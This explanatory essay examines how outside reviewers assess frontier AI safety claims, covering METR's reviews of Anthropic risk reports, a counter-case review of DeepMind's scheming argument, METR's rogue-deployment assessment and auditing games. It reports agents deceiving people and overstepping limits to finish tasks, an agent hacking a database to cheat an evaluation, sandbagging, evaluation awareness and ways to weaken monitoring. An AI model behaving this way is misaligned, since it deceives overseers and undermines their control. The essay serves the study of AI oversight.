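| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its risk reports must become more thorough | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |

METR agreed that the risk was very low, though it was not sure that the first claim was enough to make it low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use, which had produced no credible report that the model had largely automated any risky science. Anthropic had privately shared further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful, but it still needed the outside evidence to reach its conclusion.

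A developer's conclusion can be true even if the developer hasn't shown it to be true. A doctor who reads the wrong patient's blood test may correctly declare someone healthy, but the same method could fail the next patient. Likewise, the agreement on risk applies only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. The criticism of the survey matters for later models because the same survey could have produced the same reassuring answers about a model much closer to replacing researchers.

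METR's grades partly obscure this distinction. METR grades an issue as critical if it is likely to affect the report's conclusion, so an argument can fail badly and still have no critical issues if other evidence supports its conclusion. METR found no critical issues in the May review, but the most important finding is its statement that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have graded some issues as critical.

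### What changed in August 2026

In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic's main change was to raise its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). This is the risk that a model entrusted with important work would act against its developer's intentions. Anthropic kept the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in that rating, partly because its best task-based tests were now saturated.

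Anthropic also rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as worse than before, after discovering a gap that had gone unnoticed for 11 months in its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests. METR had not reviewed the chemical and biological sections of the February report. It might have missed the gap even if it had, because Anthropic itself did not know about it. The question about training pressure turned out better because METR happened to ask about the right thing.

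The argument about misalignment had grown to eight main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). One is that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that Anthropic does not know about. Four claims support this one. Two are that experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". The other two concern how models come out of training, and for these Anthropic says only "somewhat unlikely".

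Four moderately strong pieces of evidence can add up to a very strong one only if they do not share a weakness, and some of these might. If earlier models also recognised that they were being tested, both the past experience and the current assessment would look better than they should. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its argument and accepts that it may be more common than the company believes. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that the company also admits models may understand its monitoring better than researchers think. METR had made evaluation awareness its main objection five months earlier.

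METR published its first review of the new report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers called it "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

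The second review was much more thorough. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

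These two findings are compatible, since an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. The second finding is still a serious disagreement, because a company that thinks its models are below the threshold has less reason to prepare for what comes next.

By comparing the public and private versions, METR also learned that Anthropic was less sure of one claim than readers of the public version could have known. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up AI gave its research at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure might plausibly exceed two.

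METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions fit the number, but readers of the public wording could not tell how close the number was to two.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as the work of colleagues, went further, judging that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

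In May, METR objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it. Within six months, this had become the main point in dispute. Reviewers who only check an argument can therefore sometimes see where it will fail next.

### What a determined developer could get away with

Critics of confirmatory review object that the developer chooses which risks and models the report covers and how the claims are worded. METR said in a footnote that the February argument did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces that the company had models of the Mythos class in February. Anthropic had therefore had more capable models for months when METR agreed in May that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low.

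A developer that set out to mislead its reviewers could leave out an unwelcome test, describe its monitoring as it was meant to work rather than as it actually works, or answer questions falsely. Reviewers can spot contradictions between documents, but they may well miss a false account that is consistent throughout. In 2025 METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although it considered those estimates important to its judgement of what the model could do.

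As a precaution, METR gave Anthropic a checklist in 2025 of ten assumptions that METR's conclusions depended on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. Another was that nobody had seen it deliberately underperform on tests. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain its answer.

METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers. It also asked to interview employees who had not yet seen them, so that it could compare the two accounts. And it asked whether any whistleblower had complained about the report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of the company breaking its safety policy in connection with sabotage risks.

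These precautions make lying riskier, because a false answer on a checklist is a specific statement that many employees could recognise as untrue, while an omission can go unnoticed. However, the precautions were only partly in place when METR published. It had managed to interview one employee and found no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is far too few to rule out a coordinated deception.

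Defenders of confirmatory review can also point out that the errors METR found look like honest mistakes. The mistaken answer about training pressure and the miscounted survey response are both consistent with a company believing its own account and not checking it hard enough. Such errors are probably more common than deceit, and reviewers can catch them by asking careful questions. METR's objection about partly automated research also shows that it did not simply accept Anthropic's framing.

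This defence is convincing if the developer wants to find its own mistakes. If it doesn't, confirmatory review makes deception harder but doesn't prevent it. METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in all five reviews. This may be because the risk was low each time, or because reviewers who start from the developer's argument seldom reject its conclusion, and five agreements aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

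METR could also draw on evidence outside the developer's argument, namely Opus 4's limited abilities in 2025 and the uneventful public use of Opus 4.6 in the spring of 2026. Such evidence won't always be available. The August report covers a model that Anthropic calls only "Model 2", which apparently hasn't been released and so would have no record of public use. As models become more capable, reviewers will have to rely more on the developer's argument itself, and a developer with a valuable model to release will have more reason to overstate its strength.

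## Trying to prove a safety claim wrong

Some safety engineers think a reviewer should try to show that the system is unsafe, because they see confirmation bias as the main danger in a developer's argument. A reviewer who only checks whether each step follows may end up with the same bias.

The best-known advocate of this view is Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* summarises the complaint that people who write a safety case start by presuming the system is safe enough, which encourages confirmation bias. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) even suggested that safety cases may do harm, apart from their cost. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the claim that engineers only write them at the end of a project, but accept that the risk of confirmation bias is real. Hobbs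 (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

The usual example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, said in a speech that the Nimrod's 2004–05 safety case had filled a lot of paper with assurances that the aircraft was safe, "when manifestly it was not". The case had missed obvious risks. Haddon-Cave blamed a culture of "paper safety" and recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

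Leveson's remedy is for reviewers to try to show that the system is unsafe. A reviewer looking for ways it could fail will ask about hazards missing from the safety case.

### A safety argument as a tree

Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, invented Assurance 2.0, a method that turns this attitude into a procedure. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a safety case as a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. The tree has one claim at the top, such as "this system is safe enough for this use". Narrower claims support it, and each of those rests on narrower ones still, until every branch ends in evidence or in an openly stated assumption. At each level, an argument explains why the lower claims are enough to establish the one above.

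Bloomfield and Rushby want the lower claims to guarantee the upper one. Suppose engineers claim that a system is safe because they have dealt with each of five hazards. The system may still be unsafe if there is a sixth. The tree therefore needs what Bloomfield and Rushby call a side-claim, that the list of hazards is complete, and this claim needs its own evidence.

They also separate a measurement from what it is supposed to show. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates this with a story from the Second World War. To decide where to add armour to its aircraft, the US Army Air Force counted the bullet holes in planes returning from combat. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engines only 1.11, which seemed to be a reason to protect the fuselage. But the count covered only planes that had survived, so it showed where a plane could take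 damage and still get home. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where there were no holes.

A reviewer challenges the tree with defeaters. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence doesn't support the claim, and a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. If a developer reports that a system "passed 1,000 tests", a reviewer might undercut the claim by objecting that almost any system will eventually pass 1,000 tests if nobody counts the failures. The developer can answer by showing that the system passed 1,000 tests in a row and failed no others. A report of the system failing in ordinary use would be a rebutting defeater.

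A claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. The developer can resolve the defeater by repairing the argument or the system, showing that the defeater is mistaken, or accepting it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, call vigorous, sceptical debate the best defence against confirmation bias. Developers keep a record of the defeaters they have answered, so that a later reviewer with the same worry can see the answer.

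The goal is "indefeasible" confidence, which means that people have searched for doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that would change the decision. A doubt may remain if someone has examined it and judged the risk small enough, but small doubts can add up. For example, a program that checks code may leave warnings for people to resolve by hand. Because people make mistakes, a hundred such warnings might be too many even if ten are acceptable.

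### The argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro that has two branches. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows its own circumstances and can use that knowledge. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

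The second branch is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of them. If both branches hold, the model's aims don't matter, so DeepMind doesn't have to prove that they are good, which would be much harder.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* is the fullest public attempt to take such an argument apart. Six people, including Bloomfield, each worked on it for about a day a week over three months, or four person-months in all. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intended main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They took up Leveson's attitude and tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy. They worked in this order:

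1. They studied safety cases and Assurance 2.0, which were new to some of them.
2. Each person read DeepMind's paper alone and listed their doubts.
3. They examined the purpose and scope of the argument, and checked its form and logic.
4. They drew a model of the system that DeepMind was describing.
5. They brainstormed ways in which the system could cause severe harm, and worked out four of them in detail.
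6. Some weighed the test results, while others checked the cited literature and looked for counter-examples.
7. They built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails.

### Undefined terms and a missing system

DeepMind had not precisely defined "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness", so nobody could say exactly what the model would have to do to refute the claim.

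The main claim also varied within the document. In its diagram, DeepMind wrote that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The abstract described the model as "almost certainly incapable" of causing such harm, and most of the text covered only harm from scheming. The reviewers understood that the broad wording was deliberate, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. The claim therefore depends heavily on the oversight, which DeepMind described only in general terms.

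DeepMind also gave no model of the system or its surroundings. A company that uses an AI model combines it with instructions, memory, software tools, access permissions, monitoring and human supervisors. The reviewers drew a diagram with 11 components and concluded that DeepMind had tested only one, the language model itself.

The other components of an AI system, such as its instructions and software, can supply what the model lacks. A model doesn't have to work out where it is running if its instructions include this. It may also need less stealth if the software around it lets it carry out a harmful plan as a series of harmless-looking steps. A model that fails a test of these abilities on its own could therefore be more dangerous as part of the full system.

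The reviewers worked out four routes to severe harm. A misaligned model could quietly weaken safety software that a more capable successor later exploits. Staff could come to rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand the systems they are supposed to control. A misaligned model could cause harm directly. Finally, an employee could make harm possible by mistake. For example, an engineer gives a coding agent too much access. The agent changes some settings, and a colleague approves the change because the automated checks pass. The new settings then fail under normal variations in load, bringing down Google's cloud service for airlines, hospitals and payment companies.

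That accident requires neither stealth nor situational awareness. It is a good objection to the broad claim in DeepMind's diagram, but it doesn't count against the narrower claim about scheming, because the model in the example isn't pursuing any hidden aim.

DeepMind appealed to expert consensus that severe harm requires basic situational awareness, but the two works it cited support only weaker claims. A 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra describes a model that deceives the people training it. The reviewers agreed that such a model would need some awareness of its situation, but the report does not establish how much. The second work, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also discusses failures that require no situational awareness, including a model that exploits flaws in how its training rewards it.

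DeepMind listed "threat modelling and examples" as its evidence for the claim that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The reviewers then looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Nobody was hiding anything in either case, but a bad change got through the ordinary checks and affected many computers or trades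 before anyone could stop it.

CrowdStrike is the better counter-example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. Both cases were also accidents, while DeepMind's argument is about a model that causes harm on purpose and has to hide its intention. But if honest mistakes regularly get past review, a saboteur who disguises an attack as a mistake may need only modest skill. The two cases therefore cast doubt on whether a scheming model needs stealth at the top human level, but they do not show that it could do without stealth.

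A third case, which the reviewers mention only briefly, fits the argument better. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale announced that it had lost €4.9 billion on unauthorised bets that one trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had made and concealed. Kerviel was a fairly junior employee, subject to a large bank's ordinary controls.

### How much a failed test proves

DeepMind's second branch rests on failed tests. Assurance 2.0 expresses the strength of such evidence as a ratio:

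P(E|C) / P(E|not C)

C is the claim and E is the evidence. The top of the ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and the bottom is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless, because it was equally likely either way. The measure comes from the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who used its logarithm.

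Suppose the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and the model fails a test of that ability. As an illustration, assume that a model without the ability would fail 95 per cent of the time and a model with it would fail 5 per cent of the time. The failure is then 19 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.95 divided by 0.05).

Now suppose a capable model would fail 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because it sometimes recognises the test and underperforms on purpose. The ratio drops to 0.95 divided by 0.40, or about 2.4, although the test result is the same.

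A reviewer who started 80 per cent confident in the claim had odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. Multiplying those odds by the ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 19 raises them to 76 to 1, or about 99 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 1 in 77 that the model has the dangerous ability. The lower ratio raises them to 9.5 to 1, or about 90 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 1 in 10.

More tests help only if they differ enough from each other. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for evidence that, given the existing evidence, would be surprising if the claim were false. DeepMind ran 11 tests of situational awareness, but nine of them required the model to notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests.

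If each test had the illustrative ratio of 2.4, 11 independent tests would give a combined ratio of more than 13,000, while three would give about 13. Even counting only three independent tests would overstate the evidence if the model had deliberately failed all the tests for the same reason.

The reviewers tried this way of weighing evidence on DeepMind's results but published categories instead of numbers. They considered the probabilities highly subjective, and they could not safely multiply the ratios because the tests overlapped too much. More precise arithmetic also would not have settled the main disputes, which were about construct validity and whether the results would carry over to real use. The two people who did the weighing found that it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were not directly useful.

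| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on those tests | Moderate |
| It lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| It fails the situational awareness tests | Moderate |
| Failing those tests means a model lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| It lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

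Only two of the five stealth tests did much to support DeepMind's claim. One required the model to do something forbidden and hide the evidence, and the other required it to get banned content past an automatic monitor. A model with excellent stealth should have done better on both. A third test, of long-term strategic rule-breaking, was harder to interpret because a model could fail it through poor planning.

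Quantifying confidence in a whole argument is harder still. One simple method multiplies the confidence in each of the claims at the bottom to get the confidence in the top claim. An argument with 20 such claims, each 95 per cent certain, would score only 36 per cent. Deleting one of them and its evidence would raise the score to 38 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby originally offered this method for comparing arguments, warning that the absolute values meant little. In August 2025 they stopped recommending it for general use, having developed methods that take more account of the argument's structure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, repeats the warning about absolute values. Only one of the practitioners who responded to its survey had a positive opinion of numerical methods.

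### Three counter-cases

In the original form of Assurance 2.0, a counter-case is an argument that the top claim is false. The reviewers set themselves the easier task of showing that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, without trying to show that the model would cause such harm.

In the first counter-case, the reviewers argue that the tests are too weak to support DeepMind's conclusion. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, the tests were narrow, and a model might be aware of its situation without acting on it. The reviewers also argue that behavioural tests alone would not be enough when failure could be catastrophic.

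Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar calculation for airliners, where catastrophic failures must occur less than about once in a billion hours. To establish that by testing alone, engineers would have to run the system for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. In practice, they rely on a thorough understanding of the design as well as tests and experience in service.

Nobody understands large AI models in that way, so this part of the counter-case would apply to all of them. It is a good argument against relying on tests alone when failure would be catastrophic, but it does not show that DeepMind did anything worse than other developers.

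The second counter-case concerns human oversight. AI systems work faster than employees and can produce more than anyone has time to check. Many copies of one model may also make the same mistake at once, which employees are less likely to do. Reviewers get tired, or learn to trust a system that is usually right. In one of DeepMind's own tests, current models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time. If AI systems also help to write the software that monitors AI, the oversight is no longer fully independent of AI.

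This is the most damaging of the three because it challenges the assumption the first branch depends on. If oversight of AI is weaker than oversight of employees, a model may need much less than top human-level stealth, so a test showing that it lacks that level would provide little reassurance. DeepMind had itself acknowledged several of these problems.

The third counter-case is that DeepMind assessed the model but not the organisation around it. Developers may update a model after testing it. Somebody needs the authority to stop a deployment when commercial pressure is high. An internally deployed model might tamper with the software that tests it. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power expect evidence about such things. But the reviewers could see only what DeepMind had published, so this counter-case shows that the published argument is incomplete. Google may well have good controls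 that the paper does not describe.

### Whether the reviewers asked too much

One objection is that the reviewers judged a research paper as if it were the basis for a deployment decision. They were open about this choice, and the evidence on DeepMind's intentions is mixed. DeepMind cited the argument in its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in its later safety framework it calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. In the paper, DeepMind described one threshold as "somewhat arbitrary" and warned readers to take its comparisons with humans "with a pinch of salt". Such caveats are ordinary in research but would be alarming in the safety case for a nuclear reactor.

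DeepMind's caution is a fair defence of the paper, but somebody may still use the argument to make a real decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about whether decision-makers understand the case in front of them. It includes an invented example, starting from the same DeepMind argument, where a robotics company decides whether to let an AI agent write code for its products. Such a company needs a safety case for the AI model itself. Barrett and colleagues note that developers do not currently provide one, so a research argument may be the best thing available.

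The severe standard also has a drawback. DeepMind received this criticism because it had published its reasoning in unusual detail, including some of its own doubts. The reviewers praised DeepMind for this but worried that public criticism might discourage other developers from doing the same.

Critics can also object that any argument can be attacked endlessly. A counter-case can succeed with one strong defeater, so the developer has to answer all of them. The DeepMind review lists 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already noted, and a determined reviewer could surely have found 20 more.

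Under Assurance 2.0, a vague suspicion has to become a specific claim that somebody can investigate, and people may stop once they are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. The reviewers asked DeepMind to estimate the risk of leaving each of its 10 known defeaters unresolved and to explain why that risk was acceptable. DeepMind had said only that its conclusion should hold for the near future. But confidence is still a judgement, and a hostile reviewer and a hopeful developer will reach it at different times. The method can't make them agree, but it helps by making them say which doubt they disagree about.

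Reviewers who look for faults may also become biased towards finding them. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that excessive caution can lead people to reject good systems. The Knight Capital example may be a small case of this bias, since the reviewers accepted a counter-example that did not meet their own definition of severe harm.

The most practical objection is that the review was slow. One round of criticism took four person-months, and the review appeared almost a year after DeepMind's paper. DeepMind had meant its conclusion to apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors for about four months, so the review came too late to affect any decision about those models.

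A faster review seems possible. The reviewers report that many of their eventual findings were already among the doubts team members wrote down after their first reading. Members with more experience in AI and safety assurance spotted more. If the team had been in closer contact with DeepMind, it could have rejected the argument early, asked for the missing definitions and system model, and saved the detailed work for a better version of the argument.

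This also weakens the evidence for Assurance 2.0. The reviewers credit the method with revealing important concerns, but one of them helped to invent it, and they had no comparison group working without it. They had all studied the method before their first reading, so it may have helped them even then. Still, a few experienced people reading to find faults might have produced much of the same criticism in a week.

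## The view that reviewers must run their own tests

Reviewers who only read can challenge only what the developer has written down, however hostile they are. No reader of Anthropic's February report could have deduced the 11-month gap in its filters for dangerous requests, but an outsider who sent those filters a few thousand such requests might have found it.

Supporters of independent assessment want outsiders to choose the questions and gather the evidence themselves. They mainly worry that an argument can be sound while its evidence is selective, even if the developer acted in good faith. Suppose a developer writes 20 tests of hacking skill, finds that eight give erratic results and reports only the other 12. Dropping unreliable tests is normal practice. But if those eight were erratic because the model sometimes did very well, the remaining 12 make it look weaker than it is. Anyone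 who reviews the report will see 12 well-run tests and a conclusion that follows from them.

*We need 3rd party training run assessments* also points out that a developer's rushed safety staff may have no product reason to look for scheming that is hard to observe, because customers won't complain about it. Even a developer that looked carefully would struggle to convince anyone, because its evidence would be private and too sensitive to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar reason for letting outsiders see private information and publish their conclusions.

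Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies seldom make structured claims about risk that reviewers could cleanly verify or refute, and that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. This is a good reason for reviewers to investigate instead of checking paperwork, but the lack of settled methods also weakens their own tests.

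METR did the main confirmatory reviews of Anthropic's reports, but it soon wanted to do more than check them. The month after its first review, METR announced in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it would regularly make its own assessments of whether the industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its AI systems.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR published the first of these assessments, the *Frontier Risk Report*, in May 2026. It concerned AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR asked whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run by themselves without human knowledge or permission. The work had four phases:

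1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning. It also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR ran its own tests on these models and on public ones, and combined the results with the companies' information and published research.
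3. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what private information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report on all four companies. They saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, although they could redact their own information or, earlier on, withdraw silently.

METR organised the evidence into means (the harmful actions that agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

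For the part on means, METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, agents have to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They completed some tasks that would take a person weeks. They did much worse when a challenge required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

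To assess motive, METR relied mostly on real incidents, which it collected from public reports, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests, where agents sometimes cheated. It put little weight on benchmarks of models' inclination to misbehave or on staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. It rated each incident by how far the agent had overstepped its instructions and how much it had done to hide this. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

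On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from a company that actively investigated, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

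METR could not have reached this conclusion by checking a developer's argument. It saw some of the cheating only because it ran the tests itself, and it could compare private incidents across four companies that do not normally share them with each other.

METR chose the question and many of the tests, but much of the evidence still came from the companies. METR relied on what they told it about their monitoring, and it had to trust their statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' written reasoning to look legible. Anthropic had given METR a mistaken answer to a closely related question in 2025.

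### Assessing companies instead of releases

Outside testers usually examine one model shortly before its public release. METR argued against relying on this practice in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and a misaligned agent could do harm during that period. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* mentions a real case in which an internal OpenAI agent hacked a production database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

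The risk of a rogue deployment also depends on the company using the model. The same agent is more dangerous in a company that gives it broad permissions and rarely reads its logs. METR therefore assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not a release was due. METR considers this much more promising for risks from misalignment than checking single models at release.

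Periodic reports go out of date between editions. The assessment window closed in mid-March and the report appeared in May, with a warning that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months. A reader in August would have needed a new assessment, but METR tentatively planned the next one for late 2026.

In a later proposal, METR recommends that developers work with it to produce and publish evidence on three subjects:

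- alignment: what the developer's internal incidents reveal, and whether its training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment;
- control: whether the developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm without anyone catching them;
- acceleration: how much AI is speeding up the developer's own progress.

The question about suppressed evidence is the most valuable addition. If a developer trains a model not to misbehave in ways that people notice, the misbehavior may become rarer or only harder to notice. The list of incidents would be equally short in both cases, so an outsider needs to know how the training worked to tell which happened.

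METR took up the third subject in its November 2026 study of Anthropic. By then, Anthropic had started giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. The stated aim was to narrow the gap between how well evaluators and the company understand Anthropic's systems.

### Searching for a planted fault

Nobody can look up whether METR's conclusions were right. To find out how well outsiders detect hidden faults, researchers run auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model and ask people who do not know what it is to look for it.

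*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example. During training, an automatic scorer called a reward model often rates a language model's answers. The team trained a model on invented documents about flaws in such scorers, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed the scorers would reward, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong.

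Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them could examine its internal workings and training data, and they discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

This suggests that access matters a great deal, but the evidence is one failure by one team. The training data also made the fault unusually easy to find, because it included documents that practically described it. A developer's real data might contain no such documents.

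*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder search. One team trained five models, of which two sandbagged, meaning that they deliberately underperformed on some tests, and three were honest. To prove that a sandbagging model was hiding an ability, the team had to show that a password raised its score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one task. The team could also give any model harmless oddities, such as too many double negatives, to raise false suspicions. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

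In the first phase, the searchers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than chance.

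Training on a single worked example of the right answer brought every sandbagging model up to its full ability. Some honest models also improved, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. But a reviewer who needs to know what a model can do may not have to prove that it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training for now, but warn that it may work less well on a model that underperforms for its own reasons than on a password-locked one.

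The game was close to a worst case because the first team acted like a developer determined to fool its evaluators. It also involved only ten models, including those from a practice round, and one team of searchers, which is too few for a reliable detection rate.

### Fifty-six models and an automated searcher

Estimating rates requires many more searches. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They planted each in four ways, which gave 56 models, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each search, and the search counted as a success if any of them was right.

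The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of searches with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many different openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings did less well overall, and one meant to steer the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

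This is consistent with the 2025 game. Some tools produced useful evidence, but the agent ignored it, could not separate it from noise or failed to turn it into a correct guess. Deep access helps only searchers who can use the evidence it provides. The three successful teams in 2025 also had the training data, which the agent lacked.

The results also depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of searches when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less when the model had learned from examples of the behaviour, and most of that benefit disappeared with the stronger training against confession. Natural faults do not come with 40,000 documents describing them, as these planted ones did, so the lower rates are probably the better guide. The successful teams in 2025 also searched a model trained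 on such documents.

### What a failed search is worth

A reviewer can use these rates to work out how reassuring a clean result is. If 200 out of 1,000 models have a hidden fault, the chance that a given model is faulty is 20 per cent before any search. For simplicity, this example assumes that searchers never raise a false alarm.

| Chance of finding a fault that is there | Faulty models found | Faulty models missed | Chance that a model with a clean result is faulty |
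|---|---|---|---|
| 35.5% (AuditBench agent, chat only) | 71 | 129 | 13.9% (129 of 929) |
| 58% (AuditBench agent, best tool) | 116 | 84 | 9.5% (84 of 884) |
| 95% (imaginary) | 190 | 10 | 1.2% (10 of 810) |

The first search lowers the chance of a fault only from 20 to about 14 per cent. "We looked and found nothing" is true in all three rows, but it is strong evidence only in the last, where the search would almost certainly have found a fault if one existed.

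A reviewer who reports a clean result should say how likely the search was to find a problem if there was one. One way to estimate this is to have the developer mix a few altered copies of the model in with the real one and count how many the reviewers catch. Another is to measure how much separate reviewers' findings overlap. Either figure would be more useful to a reader than the number of hours spent searching.

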